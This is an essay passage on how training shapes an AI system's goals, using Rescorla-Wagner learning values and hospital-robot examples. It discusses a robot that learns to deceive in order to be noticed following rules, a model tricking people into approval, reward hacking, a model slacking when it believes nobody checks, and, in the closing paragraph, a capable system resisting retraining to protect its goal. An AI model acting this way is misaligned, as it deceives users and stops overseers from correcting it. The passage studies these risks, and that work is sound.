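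Another weakness of immediate choice is that it gives a low score to a leader who has made up his mind. If Ana's neighbour wants only to sit and finish his jigsaw, his next move is nearly certain, so a helper could raise his score by distracting him. Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to serve the other agent's reward. In the foraging and tag games, they also calculated the leader's choice directly from its policy, which nobody can do with a person.

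Still, a robot with this goal would do better in some of Ana's situations than one that wanted smiles or thanks. It would replace the battery in the smoke alarm, because a fire could kill the man and leave him with no options. A faked smile would also not satisfy its goal. So although the number of someone's options is still only a sign of welfare, it seems a better one than a smile.

### Training an AI system to care

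A more direct method is to reward an AI system for treating people well. Byrnes discusses a case much like Turner's robot, in which a trainer secretly presses a reward button when they notice a robot following the rules. Turner's argument suggests the robot could come to care about the rules, but Byrnes thinks it would acquire a "desire to be noticed following the rules" and would deceive people when that served this desire.

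In Rescorla and Wagner's model, this prediction depends on the trainer sometimes failing to notice when the robot follows the rules. Suppose the robot follows the rules on 20 occasions, and the trainer notices every other time and gives it a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, being noticed ends up with a value of about 0.71, and following the rules with a value of about 0.17. With further training these values approach 1 and 0, as Byrnes would expect. But if the trainer notices every time, the two values are equal, and the reward doesn't favour either goal. The prediction also requires that the robot can tell when the trainer has noticed.

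Developers might instead try to build something like Approval Reward into an AI system. Byrnes thinks that systems trained mainly by reinforcement learning won't have it unless programmers put it there, and that nobody yet knows how. Language models already behave to some extent as if they had it, which he thinks is because they learned to imitate people, but he takes no position on whether this would last as they become more capable. He is also strongly concerned that such a drive wouldn't work in a very capable system, which might, for example, find ways to trick people into approving of it. He has no measurements to settle these questions.

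Some companies also train language models on stated values. Brown and Young mention character training and Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles. A model trained this way might come to care about its users' welfare, or it might only learn to say what its trainers like to read. Asking the model about its values won't show which happened, since it would give the same answers either way. In the *Shallow Beliefs* experiment, documents changed what a model said about reward hacking but didn't stop it from becoming misaligned.

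A better test would put the model in situations like Ana's. For example, it might find an error in a user's medical notes that nobody would blame it for missing, or have to tell a user that his favourite treatment doesn't work. Researchers could combine this with the method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3, and train two copies of the model to hold different beliefs about whether anyone will check. A model that wants its users to be well should correct the error whichever belief it holds, while a model that wants approval should make less effort when it believes that nobody will check.

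### What further training does

When a learned goal differs from what is rewarded, further training tends to move the goal towards what is rewarded, whether or not that improves the goal. Suppose a hospital has two robots, one that wants patients to smile and one that wants them to be well. If the hospital starts to reward good results on medical tests, the first robot will get less reward when patients fake their smiles, and its goal may improve. If the hospital instead starts to reward high scores on satisfaction surveys, the second robot will get less reward whenever it insists on a treatment that patients dislike, and it may learn to please them instead.

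Under the learning rule, a value fades without reward whether it belongs to the patient's smile or to the patient's health.

Real systems don't always change so easily. Brown and Young trained 96 of their agents in two stages, first to find one object and then to find another. The agents still valued features of the first object after 3 million steps of training on the second. This is consistent with the learning rule, because the mazes in the second stage contained only the new object, so the agents never had a chance to learn that reaching the old one no longer brought reward. To remove a goal, trainers probably have to give the system chances to pursue it without reward.

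The agents' existing values also affected what they learned next. When the two objects shared a feature, such as being crosses, the agents came to value that feature more. But they valued the new object's other feature much less than they would have otherwise.

Rescorla and Wagner's model predicts that what a system learns to value first limits what it learns to value later. Suppose a system already gives its users' approval a value of 0.8, and its trainers then reward it with 1 on occasions when it both pleases users and does them good. Approval and doing good share the remaining 0.2 equally, so approval ends up with a value of 0.9 and doing good with 0.1. If the system had started with a value of 0.8 for doing good instead, the final values would be reversed. So it may be worth giving a system a good goal before training that would otherwise teach it a worse one, though a bad goal that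 it learns early will be equally hard to displace.

A capable system might also try to protect its goal. Byrnes points out that an AI system that can plan ahead and wants to cure cancer will also want to keep wanting this until it finds a cure. It therefore has a reason to resist any training that would change what it wants, much as Ana had a reason to pay the nurse in advance when she expected to stop caring. Both hospital robots would have this reason, so the one that wants smiles might resist the medical tests as firmly as the other resists the surveys.
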